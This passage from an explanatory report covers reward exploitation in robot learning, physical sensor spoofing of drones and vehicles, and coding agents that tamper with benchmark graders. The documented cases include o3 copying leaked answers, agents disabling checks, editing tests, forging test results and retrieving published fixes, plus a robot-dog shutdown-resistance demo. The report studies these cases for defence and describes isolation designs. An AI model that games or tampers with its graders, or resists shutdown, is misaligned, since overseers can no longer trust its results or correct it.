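The overall figure was high because there were so many easy failures. To find out what Robometer had missed, Luo and colleagues rescored a larger set of recordings with different instructions. With the instruction "Pick up the cup", every average score fell below 0.02, so the instruction did affect the scores. But when the instruction named the upper drawer, recordings of the middle drawer opening still scored higher than recordings of the upper one, at 0.75 against 0.60. Robometer could recognise a drawer opening but not whether it was the right drawer. Liang and colleagues had trained it to give no progress to recordings paired with another task's instruction. Luo and colleagues recommend adding recordings of the same action performed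 on a different object in the scene.

To explain why success rose as well, Luo and colleagues treat training as a compromise between earning more reward and staying close to the starting policy. The best compromise changes the probability of each possible attempt τ as follows:

new probability of τ ∝ old probability of τ × e^(r(τ)/β).

Here r(τ) is the attempt's reward, and a larger β keeps the policy closer to its starting point. When β is large, an outcome becomes more common exactly when its average reward exceeds the average over all attempts. Robometer gave successes an average reward of 0.64 and wrong-drawer failures 0.61, compared with 0.32 over all attempts. Both outcomes therefore became more common, even though the failures scored slightly lower than the successes, and attempts that had achieved little became less common.

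Individual trials fit this explanation. In a second study with a different starting policy and drawer layout, Luo and colleagues compared the same trials before and after training. Of the attempts that made little progress before training, 302 became successes and 189 became wrong-drawer failures. Only 45 successes turned into wrong-drawer failures.

The second check does work when stronger optimisation makes success fall, as it can. In a restricted experiment, the policy was frozen and training could only change which of 24 fixed noise inputs it received. In one run, wrong-drawer failures rose from 8 to 54 out of 64 attempts, while successes fell from 12 to 4.

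The cube task tested whether the rule could predict exploitation before training. Luo and colleagues made predictions for three arrangements of the cubes. The starting policy chose a cube mostly by its position, so each wrong stack tended to replace a correct one. They therefore compared the scores of wrong stacks with those of correct stacks, rather than with those of all attempts. In the arrangement where wrong stacks scored higher than correct ones, wrong stacks rose from 20% to 69% of attempts after training. In the other two, they fell from 18% to zero.

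A developer can apply the same test before training by running the starting policy, labelling the outcomes and comparing the average score for each outcome. This took between 120 and 512 attempts, and the predictions were right in all nine studies, although Luo and colleagues made two of them after training. The developer must also know which failure to label, and someone who had not thought of a gripper hovering in front of the lens would not count it separately.

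Wan and colleagues propose scoring the policy before and after training with a panel of graders not used in training. The panel's gain divided by the training grader's gain shows how much of the improvement also appears in other graders' scores. This check helps only if the panel's weaknesses differ from the training grader's. RoboReward-8B gave successes and wrong-drawer failures the same average score, 0.95, so adding it to a panel would not have exposed Robometer's mistake. The simulator's joint positions revealed the mistake because they do not depend on interpreting an image.

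### Putting the other objects back

Luo and colleagues removed the effect by changing the images that Robometer scores. After each simulated attempt, their software copies the simulator's state and, in the copy, moves every object the instruction does not name back to its initial position. It then renders the frames again and sends them to Robometer. If the arm opened only the upper drawer, the new images show that drawer back where it started and the middle drawer still shut. This removes the causal path from the unnamed objects to the grader.

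The average score for wrong-drawer failures fell from 0.61 to 0.19, below the new overall average of 0.27. Training on the re-rendered images then worked about as well as training on the actual drawer opening. In the cube arrangement that had gone wrong, success rose from 19% to 82% and the wrong stacks disappeared.

Rendering the frames again without moving anything back did not help, so the improvement came from the reset. Luo and colleagues also tried giving no reward whenever an unnamed object moved. That failed in the drawer task because successful attempts often nudged the other drawers.

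The method needs a simulator that can restore objects to their earlier positions, so a lab that trains with a physical camera cannot use it directly. In both tasks, the simulator could also have supplied the true outcome as the reward. Re-rendering is more useful when a developer can say which objects should not move but cannot easily write a rule for success. It would not stop a gripper from hiding the target, because it resets the objects but not the arm.

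### Has a robot deliberately tampered with a sensor?

The grasping robot and the drawer policies show trained exploitation, in which behaviour that scored well became more common. None of these experiments provides evidence of deliberate tampering, which would require an agent to interfere with a sensor in order to change its reading.

A physical system can exploit the way it is scored without having anything like an intention. Dharna and colleagues describe a 2002 experiment in which Bird and Layzell used an evolutionary algorithm to design a circuit that would oscillate 25,000 times a second. The algorithm tested its designs on a real circuit board and scored the output over 2 milliseconds. One circuit earned a nearly perfect score, but an oscilloscope showed that its frequency fluctuated rapidly. It was amplifying radio waves from nearby computers, with the tracks on the circuit board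 acting as an antenna. The experimenters had not considered that a circuit could use those radio waves to score well.

The clearest examples of an agent blocking a camera come from thought experiments and purpose-built simulations. The photograph of an open drawer is hypothetical. The camera-blocking test by Farquhar and colleagues took place in a small grid world. The agent earned 1 point for each block it pushed into the hole and lost only 0.01 per step, so it could score higher by taking extra steps to stop the camera from ending the episode after the first block. REALab's movable reward blocks are also artificial. These simulations show that agents can learn to tamper when tampering increases their reward, but they don't measure how often physical robots have the opportunity.

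A brief search of research from 2025 and 2026 found no case of a deployed robot, or an agent running other physical equipment, deliberately altering, covering or bypassing a sensor. The closest result was Palisade Research's *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!*, a staged demonstration in which a language model controlling a robot dog sometimes acted to prevent its own shutdown. The demonstration did not involve a measuring sensor.

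This absence is weak evidence that robots do not tamper, because researchers have rarely looked for even the simpler, trained kind of exploitation. Wan and colleagues found no shared benchmark that measures how easily a robot policy can exploit different graders. Their search ended in July 2026, before CriticHack appeared. Developers of reward models mostly report on the robustness of their own models.

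## Faked sensor signals and where to place independent sensors

The research on robots contains no clear case of a robot deliberately faking a sensor signal, but people have faked signals to drones, cars and robot sensors many times. The attackers in the cases below were all people, mostly researchers who built equipment and aimed it at a vehicle from outside. These attacks still matter for measuring agents, because a sensor responds to a false signal in the same way whoever produces it, and engineers have spent more than a decade testing defences against them.

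### Attacks on drones and vehicles

A satellite-navigation receiver calculates its position from the arrival times of radio signals from several satellites. *Drone Hack* (Shepard, Bhatti and Humphreys, 2012) describes a test at White Sands Missile Range in the United States on an unmodified five-foot drone, of a type that police use, hovering on autopilot about 18 metres up. From a hilltop 620 metres away, the team transmitted counterfeit GPS signals slightly stronger than the real ones, and the drone's receiver followed them immediately. When the false signals implied that the drone was drifting, the autopilot flew it the opposite way to compensate. The team gained short-term control in all three dimensions. Steering precisely would have been much harder, because the attacker has to know the drone's true position to within metres at every moment.

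The team forced the drone downward by spoofing its GPS signals, even though its altimeter worked correctly throughout and its software ignored the height reported by GPS. The attack worked because the software still used the vertical speed from GPS to predict the height before each altimeter reading.

GPS spoofing now affects ordinary traffic. EconoTimes' *GPS Interference Raises Civilian Flight Risks as Spectrum Contest Grows* (2026) cites a working group's estimate of 41,000 spoofed flights in one month. According to *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management (UTM)* (2026), spoofing has also interfered with US border-protection drones near Mexico. Shepard and colleagues called for a cryptographic signature in civilian signals, and Europe's Galileo satellites have offered one as an operational service since July 2025. The European GNSS Service Centre's *Celebrating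 one year of Galileo OSNMA* (2026) reports that all trucks and buses newly registered in the EU since December 2025 must have a tachograph (a device that records driving time) that can check this signature.

Lidar measures distances by timing laser pulses that bounce off objects. A laser aimed at the sensor can add objects to its readings or erase them. Sato, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, tested this on a private road. A person drove a car carrying a lidar at up to 60 km/h towards a pedestrian standing beside the lane, while a roadside device tracked the lidar from up to 110 metres away. At 60 km/h, the attack hid the pedestrian from the detection software at least 96% of the time until the car was 20 metres away, roughly its braking distance. In another test, driving software controlled a small vehicle at 5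 km/h. The vehicle stopped 7 metres short of an inflatable mock car when the laser was off, but hit the mock car when the laser was on.

Some newer lidars vary the timing of their pulses or mark them with a pattern so they can reject pulses from other sources. A modified attack on a lidar with marked pulses still succeeded every time at 60 km/h when the pedestrian was more than 40 metres away. Its success rate was 50% between 20 and 30 metres, but this figure means little because the software detected the pedestrian only 49% of the time at that distance without an attack. Manufacturers cannot strengthen the marking indefinitely, because more elaborate patterns need more laser power, which could harm people's eyes.

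Vehicles and robots also use lidar to work out where they are by matching each scan to earlier scans or a map. *SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2025) caused position errors of more than 4.2 metres, wider than a typical lane, in three such localization programs on ground vehicles. *D-SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2026) extended the attack to indoor spaces with many distinct features, where scan matching is normally reliable. The researchers recorded data from a robot-like sensor rig during the attack and ran three localization programs on it 100 times each. Nearly every run produced an error above 3 metres. Because the runs reused recordings, they show that the result does not depend on the software's random starting conditions, but not that the attack would work in many different buildings.

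Two of those three programs already combined lidar with inertial sensors, which measure acceleration and rotation and do not respond to laser light, but this did not prevent the errors. The defence in *D-SLAMSpoof* instead keeps a separate position estimate from inertial data and compares its direction and speed with those of the lidar estimate. When the two disagree too much, the software discards the lidar position and continues with the inertial one. In simulation, 96% of the detector's alarms were correct, and it caught 97% of the spoofing.

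Sound at the right pitch can disrupt inertial sensors by making the tiny moving part inside a gyroscope vibrate. *Security and Privacy in the Emerging Cyber-Physical World* (2021) describes experiments in which this crashed drones, and *Sensor Defense In-Software (SDI)* (2019) reports that self-balancing scooters, smartphones and virtual-reality headsets are also vulnerable. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) note in *SoK*, a survey of 121 papers, that such attacks need close range and careful aim. Some flight controllers now carry several inertial units that resonate at different pitches, so that one sound is less likely to disturb them all.

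A picture of an object, such as a photograph of an open drawer, can fool a system that relies on a camera. *Deep Learning-Based Autonomous Driving Systems* (2021) describes an experiment in which researchers projected fake traffic signs and a vehicle interpreted them as real. The camera recorded the scene correctly, but the scene contained a projected image instead of a physical sign.

### How far these cases apply to an agent

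A tabletop arm has no radio transmitter or high-powered laser, and learning to open drawers gives it no way to obtain one. These cases therefore show only which false signals a sensor accepts when somebody supplies them, not how often an agent would spoof a sensor.

Fooling a sensor is also easier than fooling a whole vehicle. Zhang and colleagues found that many attacks lose their effect later in the driving software, because it combines several sensors and tracks objects over time. An attacker may have to keep up the deception over many camera frames. A score often has less protection. In the drawer task, the grader judges an image taken after the arm has finished, so one false image is enough. The evaluator can make the deception harder by using several images taken at times the controller cannot predict.

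In other ways an agent is better placed than these attackers were. *D-SLAMSpoof* assumes the attacker has no access to the vehicle's software or sensor data. An agent under test may have access to both. It is also already in the scene, and its task requires it to move the objects being measured. A robot's controller continuously receives the robot's position, whereas someone steering a drone by spoofing needs a separate way to track it. Defences against agents therefore have to cover simple interference from inside the system or scene, as well as sophisticated signals sent from outside.

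### Three sensors and a shared cause

Adding sensors helps only if they do not make the same mistakes at the same time. Suppose that three sensors each wrongly report an open drawer in 5% of failed trials, and a trial passes only if all three report success. If their errors are independent, all three are wrong together in

0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.000125,

or 0.0125% of failed trials. If one cause is behind all their errors, they are wrong together in 5% of failed trials, which is 400 times as often.

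Most real arrangements lie between these extremes. If a shared cause makes all three sensors wrong in 0.5% of failed trials and their remaining errors are independent, they are wrong together in about 0.51% of those trials. Adding a fourth sensor with the same weakness would lower this only to about 0.50%, while removing the shared cause would lower it to about 0.01%.

The evaluator's error rates also depend on how it combines the sensors' reports. If each of three sensors independently reports success for 5% of failures, requiring all three to report success passes 0.0125% of failures, while requiring only two passes 0.725%. But requiring all three also rejects more genuine successes, about 14% if each sensor independently misses 5% of them.

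These calculations treat 5% as fixed, but an agent trained on the verdicts may learn behaviour that fools all three sensors, just as the wrong drawer fooled two separately developed reward models in CriticHack.

Park and Yoo (2026), in *Rigid-Covert GNSS Spoofing of UAV Swarms*, simulated a case in which more sensors of the same kind provide no protection at all. Drones flying in a group can check their satellite positions against the distances they measure to one another. If a spoofer shifts every reported position by the same amount c, the difference between any two positions stays the same:

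(z₁ + c) − (z₂ + c) = z₁ − z₂.

No check that uses only relative positions can detect the shift, however many drones take part. One published detector flagged 1.7% of these attacks, which was below its 5% false-alarm rate. The attacks became detectable when some drones also carried an independent position reference, such as a camera that recognises landmarks. But when shared errors made these references fail together 10% of the time, the detection rate fell from 100% to 17%.

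A reference that drifts also leaves room for slow spoofing. Suppose a reference may drift at speed γ throughout a run of length T. The detector must then tolerate a disagreement of γT, or honest runs would set it off. In the worst case, a spoofer starts at time t and shifts the reported position at speed v in the same direction as the drift. The disagreement at the end is v(T − t) − γT, and the alarm sounds only if this exceeds γT. That requires

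v > 2γ / (1 − t/T).

With a drift of 1 cm per second and an attack that starts a quarter of the way through, this detector misses shifts slower than about 2.7 cm per second. Park and Yoo's simulations matched this slope closely, and random measurement noise raised the threshold by 1.3 cm per second. Detectors that test for a sudden change in the trend can do better, unless the attack and the drift begin together. An evaluator can also keep γ small by choosing a stationary reference.

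### What each defence protects

A sensor of a different physical kind helps most when no single change in the scene would fool both sensors. A photograph of an open drawer can fool a camera, but it does not move a position sensor on the drawer's rail. Using different technologies does not guarantee this protection. Zhang and colleagues describe a physical object designed to mislead a camera and a lidar together, and sound can blur a camera's images by disturbing its stabilizer.

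A second camera with a different viewpoint makes it harder to hide something. A side view, for example, might have shown the gap between the object and the simulated gripper hovering in front of it. An arm holding up a photograph would have to cover both lenses. But the second view helps little if the same grader misinterprets both images, or if the lights go out. Lidars on a vehicle may not provide a second view at all. Sato and colleagues point out that lidars interfere with one another when they scan the same area, so usually only one covers each part of the scene.

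Giving each sensor its own computer and power supply prevents one failure, or one program, from changing every reading. Passing data between sensors can undo this separation. Zhang and colleagues describe an attack in which false GPS signals corrupted lidar readings, because the software used GPS to correct the lidar for the vehicle's motion. The White Sands drone's altimeter lost its protection in a similar way. Evaluators can avoid this problem by having each sensor's computer assess that sensor's data separately before any program combines the results.

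A digital signature on a reading shows that it came from the holder of a secret key and that nobody has altered it since. Galileo signs the navigation data its satellites broadcast, but a receiver also needs the signals' arrival times to calculate its position, and the signature does not cover those. A delayed copy of a genuine signal can therefore carry valid data and still imply a false distance. The European GNSS Service Centre's *Galileo Open Service Navigation Message Authentication adds another layer of protection* explains that the unpredictable signed content makes replaying the signal harder, but that the service does not prevent spoofing. Galileo plans a further service to authenticate the ranging signal itself.

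Signing offers less protection to a camera than to a satellite. A satellite can sign its data at the source, but a camera can sign an image only after the light has reached its lens, because the drawer cannot sign the light it reflects. If the arm holds up a photograph, the camera signs an accurate image of the photograph. The signature protects that image on its way to the grader and later in the log, but it doesn't show whether the drawer is open. Shoukry, Martin and colleagues (2016) make the general point in *Attack Resilience and Recovery using Physical Challenge Response Authentication for Active Sensors* that no digital processing can repair a signal that somebody falsified before the sensor converted it into data.

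Shoukry and colleagues propose an unpredictable physical challenge instead. They built a wheel-speed sensor that generates a magnetic field and measures how a toothed ring on the wheel changes it. The sensor switches its field off at random moments. A genuine signal then dies away, while a false one continues until the attacker notices and stops it. In more than 30 experiments, the sensor could reliably detect attackers who took 500 to 700 microseconds to react, or 100 to 200 microseconds when it took readings three times as often. They estimate that any coil strong enough for the attack would take much longer than 200 microseconds to respond.

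An ordinary webcam emits no signal that it could switch off, but the operator can add a challenge to the scene instead. *NoiSense* (2017) suggests adding one to the physical quantity being measured, to expose replayed readings. In the drawer task, a lamp could flicker in a random pattern. A replayed video would lack the current pattern, but a printed photograph would reflect the lamp much as the drawer does. To expose the photograph, the operator has to move the drawer. A small motor behind the cabinet could shift it slightly at a random moment after the arm stops, and the image should change when the drawer moves. Everitt and colleagues define tampering by asking whether changing the feature would change the grader's input, and moving the drawer physically carries out that test. Shoukry and colleagues did not need such a test because they assumed that the attacker could not alter the measured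 object, whereas a robot's task usually requires the robot to alter it.

Tamper-evident mounting leaves a visible sign when something has disturbed a sensor. Staff can seal the screws of a camera mount and fix a printed pattern to the wall within the camera's view. If the pattern appears in a different place in the image after a trial, the camera has probably moved. The evaluator can't tell from the pattern whether the arm moved the camera by accident, but should distrust the reading either way.

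A person can check the outcome without relying on any of the sensors. At White Sands, the safety pilot kept the drone under control while its navigation system was following false signals. In the drawer task, the inspector has to look at the cabinet itself before the next reset, because the camera image only shows what the grader saw. Nobody can inspect every trial of a system that runs around the clock, but random checks can still uncover frequent faking. If 5% of passes are false, inspecting 59 randomly chosen passes gives a 95% chance of finding at least one of them.

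The evaluator must also decide in advance what to do when the sensors disagree. Discarding those trials would give the agent another way to raise its score. A robot arm that succeeds in 40 of 100 trials but causes a disagreement in 30 of its failures would score 40 out of 70, or 57%. It is safer to count a disagreement as a failure until a person has checked it, and to report how many trials needed a check.

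### Placing the sensors around the robot arm

To keep sensors beyond the arm's reach, staff should start from its full extension, add the length of the longest object it can pick up, and allow for anything it could throw or push. Cables, lamps and power sockets need the same clearance as the sensors, because unplugging a camera may be easier than making it record something false. The table applies these rules to the drawer task. The staff who install the equipment can reach all of it, so the middle column lists only what the arm and its software can affect.

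| Sensor and position | What the arm or its software can reach | Faults that remain |
|---|---|---|
| Webcam on the ceiling | The view, but not the camera | A photograph or the arm itself blocks the view; the grader misreads the image |
| Second webcam at drawer height, off to one side | The view, but not the camera | Poor lighting affects both cameras; the same grader makes the same mistake twice |
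| Position sensor on the drawer's rail, behind the back panel | The sensor's reading, by moving the drawer | The sensor slips or wears out; the arm breaks the drawer off its rail |
| Joint sensors inside the arm | The readings, if the agent can run programs on the arm's control computer | The readings show where the gripper went, but not whether the drawer moved with it |
| Person who looks at the cabinet before the reset | The person's judgement, if the agent can communicate with them | Most trials go unchecked; the person makes mistakes |

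The rail sensor is the best choice for the main verdict. The arm would normally have to move the drawer to change its reading, and moving the drawer is the task. The sensor plays the same role as the simulator's record of joint positions in CriticHack, and staff can check it against a ruler before each series of trials. The cameras then serve as a check on the rail sensor and can reveal problems it would miss, such as an arm that opens the drawer by damaging the cabinet.

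For many tasks, no simple sensor can measure success the way one on a drawer rail can. For example, no simple sensor can tell whether a robot has folded a shirt properly, so evaluators have to rely more on cameras and people. It then matters more that they use separate viewpoints, take images at unpredictable times and inspect results at random. The grading computer should also control the cameras and store their images, and the agent should have no way to run commands on that computer.

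## How coding agents change their own grades

A coding agent is harder to keep away from its grader than a robot arm, because an evaluator usually has to run the agent's code on chosen inputs and check the results to find out whether it works. Comparing the code with a reference solution is unreliable, since two correct repairs of the same bug can look completely different and a wrong repair can differ from a correct one by a single character.

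Many benchmarks run the agent's code in the same environment as the tests. SWE-bench's grading software applies the agent's changes to a copy of the project in a container, runs the tests there, and determines the result from their output. Anything the agent added can affect the files and programs that the tests use. Before running the tests, the software restores the original test files but leaves other new files in place. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) showed that adding one nine-line file can make almost every test report a pass. The file falsifies the results that reach the grader without altering the tests.

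Sometimes the submitted code and the scoring code run in the same program. Houlamy and colleagues cite a model in METR's evaluations that inspected the running program and retrieved the answer the scoring code had already calculated.

### Six kinds of fault

Houlamy and colleagues sort the documented attacks into six classes. The table gives an example of each and shows whether agents used it during an evaluation or researchers found that it was possible. Terminal-Bench, named in one example, is a benchmark of command-line tasks.

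| Fault | Documented example | Source of the example |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosed answers: the agent obtains expected answers or hidden tests | The configuration file of a Cybench task contained the solution by mistake, and agents found it | Agents in NIST's evaluations |
| Forged results: the grader accepts a false report of what happened | A file added to a SWE-bench project changes the reported result of each test | A demonstration by Wang and colleagues |
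| Altered checks: the agent changes the tests, the scoring code or the tools they need | An agent disabled a check that was making a test fail | An agent in NIST's evaluations |
| Interference between test cases: one test leaves something behind that affects another | In a Terminal-Bench task, the program's first run can replace the file that the second run uses | A weakness that Houlamy and colleagues found |
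| Malformed evidence: the code's output disrupts the software that reads it | A grader reserved memory according to a number in the submission's output, so a huge number could exhaust the machine's memory | A weakness that Houlamy and colleagues found in one of their own graders |
| Misuse of permitted services: the agent uses an allowed service for something the task does not need | Agents used package managers to install newer versions of the software, which already contained the fix | Agents in NIST's evaluations |

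An attack can belong to several classes. Installing the newer version both misuses a permitted service and discloses the answer. The classes still matter when choosing defences. For example, a fresh environment for each test case prevents interference between cases, but even a grader on a separate machine has to read output that the agent's code produced.

NIST found that at least 0.2% of its SWE-bench Verified logs contained solutions that succeeded because checks had been disabled. The share is small, but these were ordinary evaluations where nobody had asked the models to attack the grader.

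### BenchJack's audit of ten benchmarks

Wang and colleagues built BenchJack to find such weaknesses before agents do. It directs a coding agent (Anthropic's Claude Code) through three stages. Claude Code first sets up the benchmark and maps where the grading software handles anything the tested agent can influence. It then searches those places for eight known types of design flaw, with help from conventional code-analysis tools. Finally, it writes an attack, runs it and revises it to raise the score as far as possible without doing any of the tasks.

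To keep the attacks realistic, the rules required each one to go through the benchmark's official starting point and use only information and actions available to a model during a normal evaluation. An attack that altered the benchmark beforehand did not count.

The ten benchmarks covered software repair, command-line work, web browsing and desktop computing, among other areas, and had between 17 and 5,030 tasks each. BenchJack reached near-perfect scores on nine of them without solving any tasks. The exception was AgentBench, where the attack worked on every task in the database section but on less than 90% of tasks overall, because the tasks vary so much.

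BenchJack reported 219 flaws, most of which affected either one task or every task in a benchmark. The number of flaws is therefore a poor measure of how easy a benchmark is to cheat. Most of the successful attacks worked because the agent shared an environment with the grader or because the grader trusted output that the agent could influence. Some of the flaws, such as scoring rules that look only for certain words, allow gaming rather than tampering.

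Wang and colleagues then had a second coding agent repair the benchmarks. After one round, the original attacks almost never worked. But when BenchJack looked for new attacks, its success rate fell by more than half on only four benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench were still easy to exploit. Wang and colleagues blame basic design choices, such as running the agent and the grader together, which a patch to the code cannot undo.

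Work continued on the four benchmarks that had responded best. After three rounds, fewer than 10% of the tasks in each were still open to attack. BenchJack found no further attacks on WebArena or OSWorld, though a stronger auditor might.

### What models do without being told to cheat

BenchJack was instructed to cheat, so its results show what a determined agent could do but not how often agents try. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) measured how often they do, using tasks that agents could solve honestly or through shortcuts. The agents cleaned data, searched server logs, reconstructed damaged records and made programs run faster. Their instructions covered only the task and where to save the results, and did not mention cheating or monitoring.

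Thaman scored correctness and cheating separately. A grader outside the sandbox recalculated the expected results using hidden data. Fixed rules were used to search the record of each run for six kinds of exploit, including reading leaked answers, altering scoring code and inventing the results of skipped steps. In a manual check of 50 flagged runs, three were false positives.

In one run where the task was to search logs, OpenAI's o3 found a folder that the instructions didn't mention. The folder already contained a list of the answers, and o3 copied it in two steps instead of searching the logs, which would have taken about eight. Its answer was correct, so the shortcut was visible only in the record of the run.

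The 13 models came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. Thaman also tested harder versions of the tasks, which took two to ten times as much work to solve honestly but offered the same shortcuts. The table gives the share of runs with at least one exploit for six of the models.

| Model | Standard tasks | Harder tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.6% | 3.9% |
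| GPT-4o | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.6% | 9.7% |
| o3 | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | 22.3% |

All 13 models had higher exploit rates on the harder tasks, although the increases for the most honest models were too small to be reliable individually. Exploits were also much more common in runs that included a fifth step, which was the first step whose result the agent could not check itself.

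DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero started from the same base model, but R1-Zero's later training relied on reinforcement learning and V3's mostly on worked examples. The gap between them suggests that reinforcement learning encourages exploits but doesn't prove it, because their later training differed in other ways too.

Thaman then hardened the environment by restricting file access, protecting the grading files, checking each step and varying the intermediate results. The exploit rate fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, while task success stayed about the same, at 82.8% compared with 83.2%. When the folder of answers was gone, o3 solved the log task legitimately. Used alone, stricter protection of the grading files reduced exploits by about 42%, and restricting file access reduced them by about 37%. The 13 models' rates on the standard tasks average about 4.6%, so the 6.5% must come from a different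 mix of runs. Thaman warns that the rules could miss new kinds of exploit, so the true rates may be higher.

These rates combine many kinds of exploit, only some of which involve changing a grader. Thaman lists tampering among the main categories for o1, o3, o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1-Zero. In a typical case, a model reasoned that changing the number of repetitions in a speed test would improve the reported result without making the program faster.

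Other evaluators have found the same behaviour. NIST reports that METR saw models modify tests and scoring code during its evaluations, often successfully. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that agents in the Hugging Face incident of July 2026 worked together on ways to fool or tamper with a benchmark's scorer. No honest solution can pass the tasks in ImpossibleBench, but Ghosh notes that models often passed them by modifying the tests or changing how the program compares values. NIST adds that some leading models cheated on most of these tasks, and that more capable models generally cheated more.

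These cases show that models sometimes tamper with graders without being told to. The rates on ImpossibleBench do not apply to ordinary work, where an agent can usually pass by solving the task.

### Looking up the published fix

An agent can also get a false pass without touching the grader. SWE-bench tasks come from real bugs that programmers have already fixed, so the fix may be in the project's later history or on the web. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain measured how often agents use these existing fixes. Jain works at Cursor, which sells a coding agent and so has a commercial interest in how people compare such agents.

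Cursor used a model to review 731 transcripts of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 Max on SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of repairs. Cursor did not tell the reviewing model which runs had passed. The model classified 63% of the successful runs as ones where Opus had retrieved the known fix instead of working it out. Opus had found the fix on the public web in 57% of all runs and in the project's history in 9%.

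Cursor then repeated the tests with both routes closed. It withheld the project's history until scoring and blocked internet access except to approved sites that supply software packages. The table compares the scores, including some from SWE-bench Multilingual, which covers several programming languages.

| Benchmark and model | History and web open | History and web closed |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro, Opus 4.8 Max | 87.1% | 73.0% |
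| SWE-bench Pro, Composer 2.5 | 74.7% | 54.0% |
| Multilingual, Opus 4.8 Max | 91.2% | 82.0% |
| Multilingual, Composer 2.5 | 79.2% | 71.6% |
| Multilingual, GPT-5.5 (highest setting) | 77.8% | 74.4% |
| Multilingual, Opus 4.6 Max | 76.3% | 76.1% |

Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, had the largest drop on SWE-bench Pro. That makes it less likely that Cursor chose the comparison to flatter its product, although Jain also uses the results to argue for private benchmarks such as Cursor's. Closing the routes also changed the ranking on the multilingual tasks, where Composer 2.5 went from about three points above Opus 4.6 Max to more than four points below it.

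Opus 4.8 Max looked up far more answers than it needed. If 63% of its successes on SWE-bench Pro used the known fix, those runs contributed about 55 of its 87 points, but closing the routes to those fixes lowered its score by only 14 points. It could apparently solve about three-quarters of those tasks without looking up the fix, perhaps partly because it had memorized some fixes in training. The drop may also overstate the effect of copied answers, because blocking the web removes documentation that an honest programmer would use.

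Some models search for answers even when none are available. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) gave eight models 20 tasks from three large software projects. Gui had blocked network access and removed all later history, and the agents could read the code but not change it. Nearly every model still searched for the fix, first in the project's history and then in its internal storage or elsewhere on the machine. Only two tasks prompted no searches, and both were minor edits, one of them to correct an email address in a copyright notice.

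Gui suggests that models learn this habit during training in environments that leak answers. The study did not test that explanation. It also counted some searches that could be ordinary engineering, such as listing installed software. None of the searches changed a grader.

Gui tested Claude Opus 4.8 separately and found almost no such behaviour. The model's only flagged action was inspecting installed packages, which was reasonable because the task was about a build failure. Gui concluded that recent Claude models no longer have the problem, but Cursor found that Opus 4.8 Max looked up fixes in more than half of its runs. The two studies used different prompts, tools and tasks, and only Cursor's main test allowed access to the web. A model that does not search in a closed environment may still copy an answer that is easy to find.

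### How much the rates depend on the setup

A single sentence in the prompt can make agents cheat several times as often. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems with one faulty test, which they could pass only by breaking an explicit rule against cheating. Such cheating is gaming rather than tampering. With OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, 4 of 68 agents cheated when they had no earlier work to look at, and 30 of 68 did when the instructions also said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat copied it in 94% of cases. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 runs of that kind.

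Jain also found that agents tried to cheat more often when they were told to keep working without stopping. Prompts can also reduce cheating. *Shortcutting the Fix* (2026) reports that telling three open-weight models to write original solutions sharply reduced their use of existing fixes, with little effect on their ability to solve the tasks. It still recommends strict isolation, since a model may ignore an instruction.

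The rates also depend on the tasks. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025), for example, uses an environment designed to make the test files easy to edit, so its rates will not match those from a well-protected benchmark.

The newest comparison of models is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. It reports how often 20 models cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, at 0.8%, while Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs and its Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives the highest rate as 62.8%, for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Rates can also change quickly between versions of a model. Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% of runs and Claude Opus 5.5 in 4.1%.

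Small differences in this ranking mean little. Gray Swan repeated each variant five times, and its uncertainty range for Claude Opus 5.5 is 1.2% to 7.8%. The company pays for its public tests itself, but also sells private evaluations to AI developers. It counts crossing other boundaries as cheating, as well as tampering with a scorer. In one scenario, an agent that was supposed to free up storage deleted a file that another team was using. An evaluator who wants to know how often a model would alter a grader therefore needs separate results for the scenarios that involve tampering with a scorer, and should test the model with the same prompts and tools as in the planned evaluation.

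## Running the tests apart from the grader

An evaluator who has to run an agent's code can still keep that code away from the expected answers and the verdict. Engineers do this through privilege separation, which means splitting a system into parts and giving each part only the access it needs, so that an attacker who takes over one part doesn't control the rest. Organisers of programming contests have faced the same problem for years. In a 2021 survey that Houlamy and colleagues cite, Mareš advises them to keep the trusted parts of a grader apart from the submissions and connect the two through a narrow interface. Contests are the easier case because a submission is one program that the grader compiles, whereas a coding agent hands over a whole environment that it has modified.

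### Where the grader can sit

The simplest place to run a grader is the container where the agent worked, and Harbor, the framework that runs Terminal-Bench and DeepSWE tasks, does this by default. According to Harbor's documentation for version 1.4 of its task format, the grading script then has access to the agent's working folder, its environment variables and any tools it installed. The script writes the score to a file in the same container. One attack in BenchJack's audit of Terminal-Bench worked because the test setup relied on a program that the agent could replace.

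A separate user account in that container gives some protection, because file permissions can then stop the agent from reading or rewriting the tests unless it gains administrator rights. METR's Task Standard, a 2024 format for defining agent tasks, runs the scoring code in the agent's container and separates the two with Unix user accounts. Harbor's *Task Structure* offers task authors the same option. *Sandboxing*, part of the UK AI Security Institute's (AISI) manual for the Inspect framework, warns evaluators not to rely on a restricted account, because a capable model may gain administrator rights inside its container. The Task Standard may no longer reflect METR's practice, since AISI has helped METR adopt the institute's open-source sandboxing tools.

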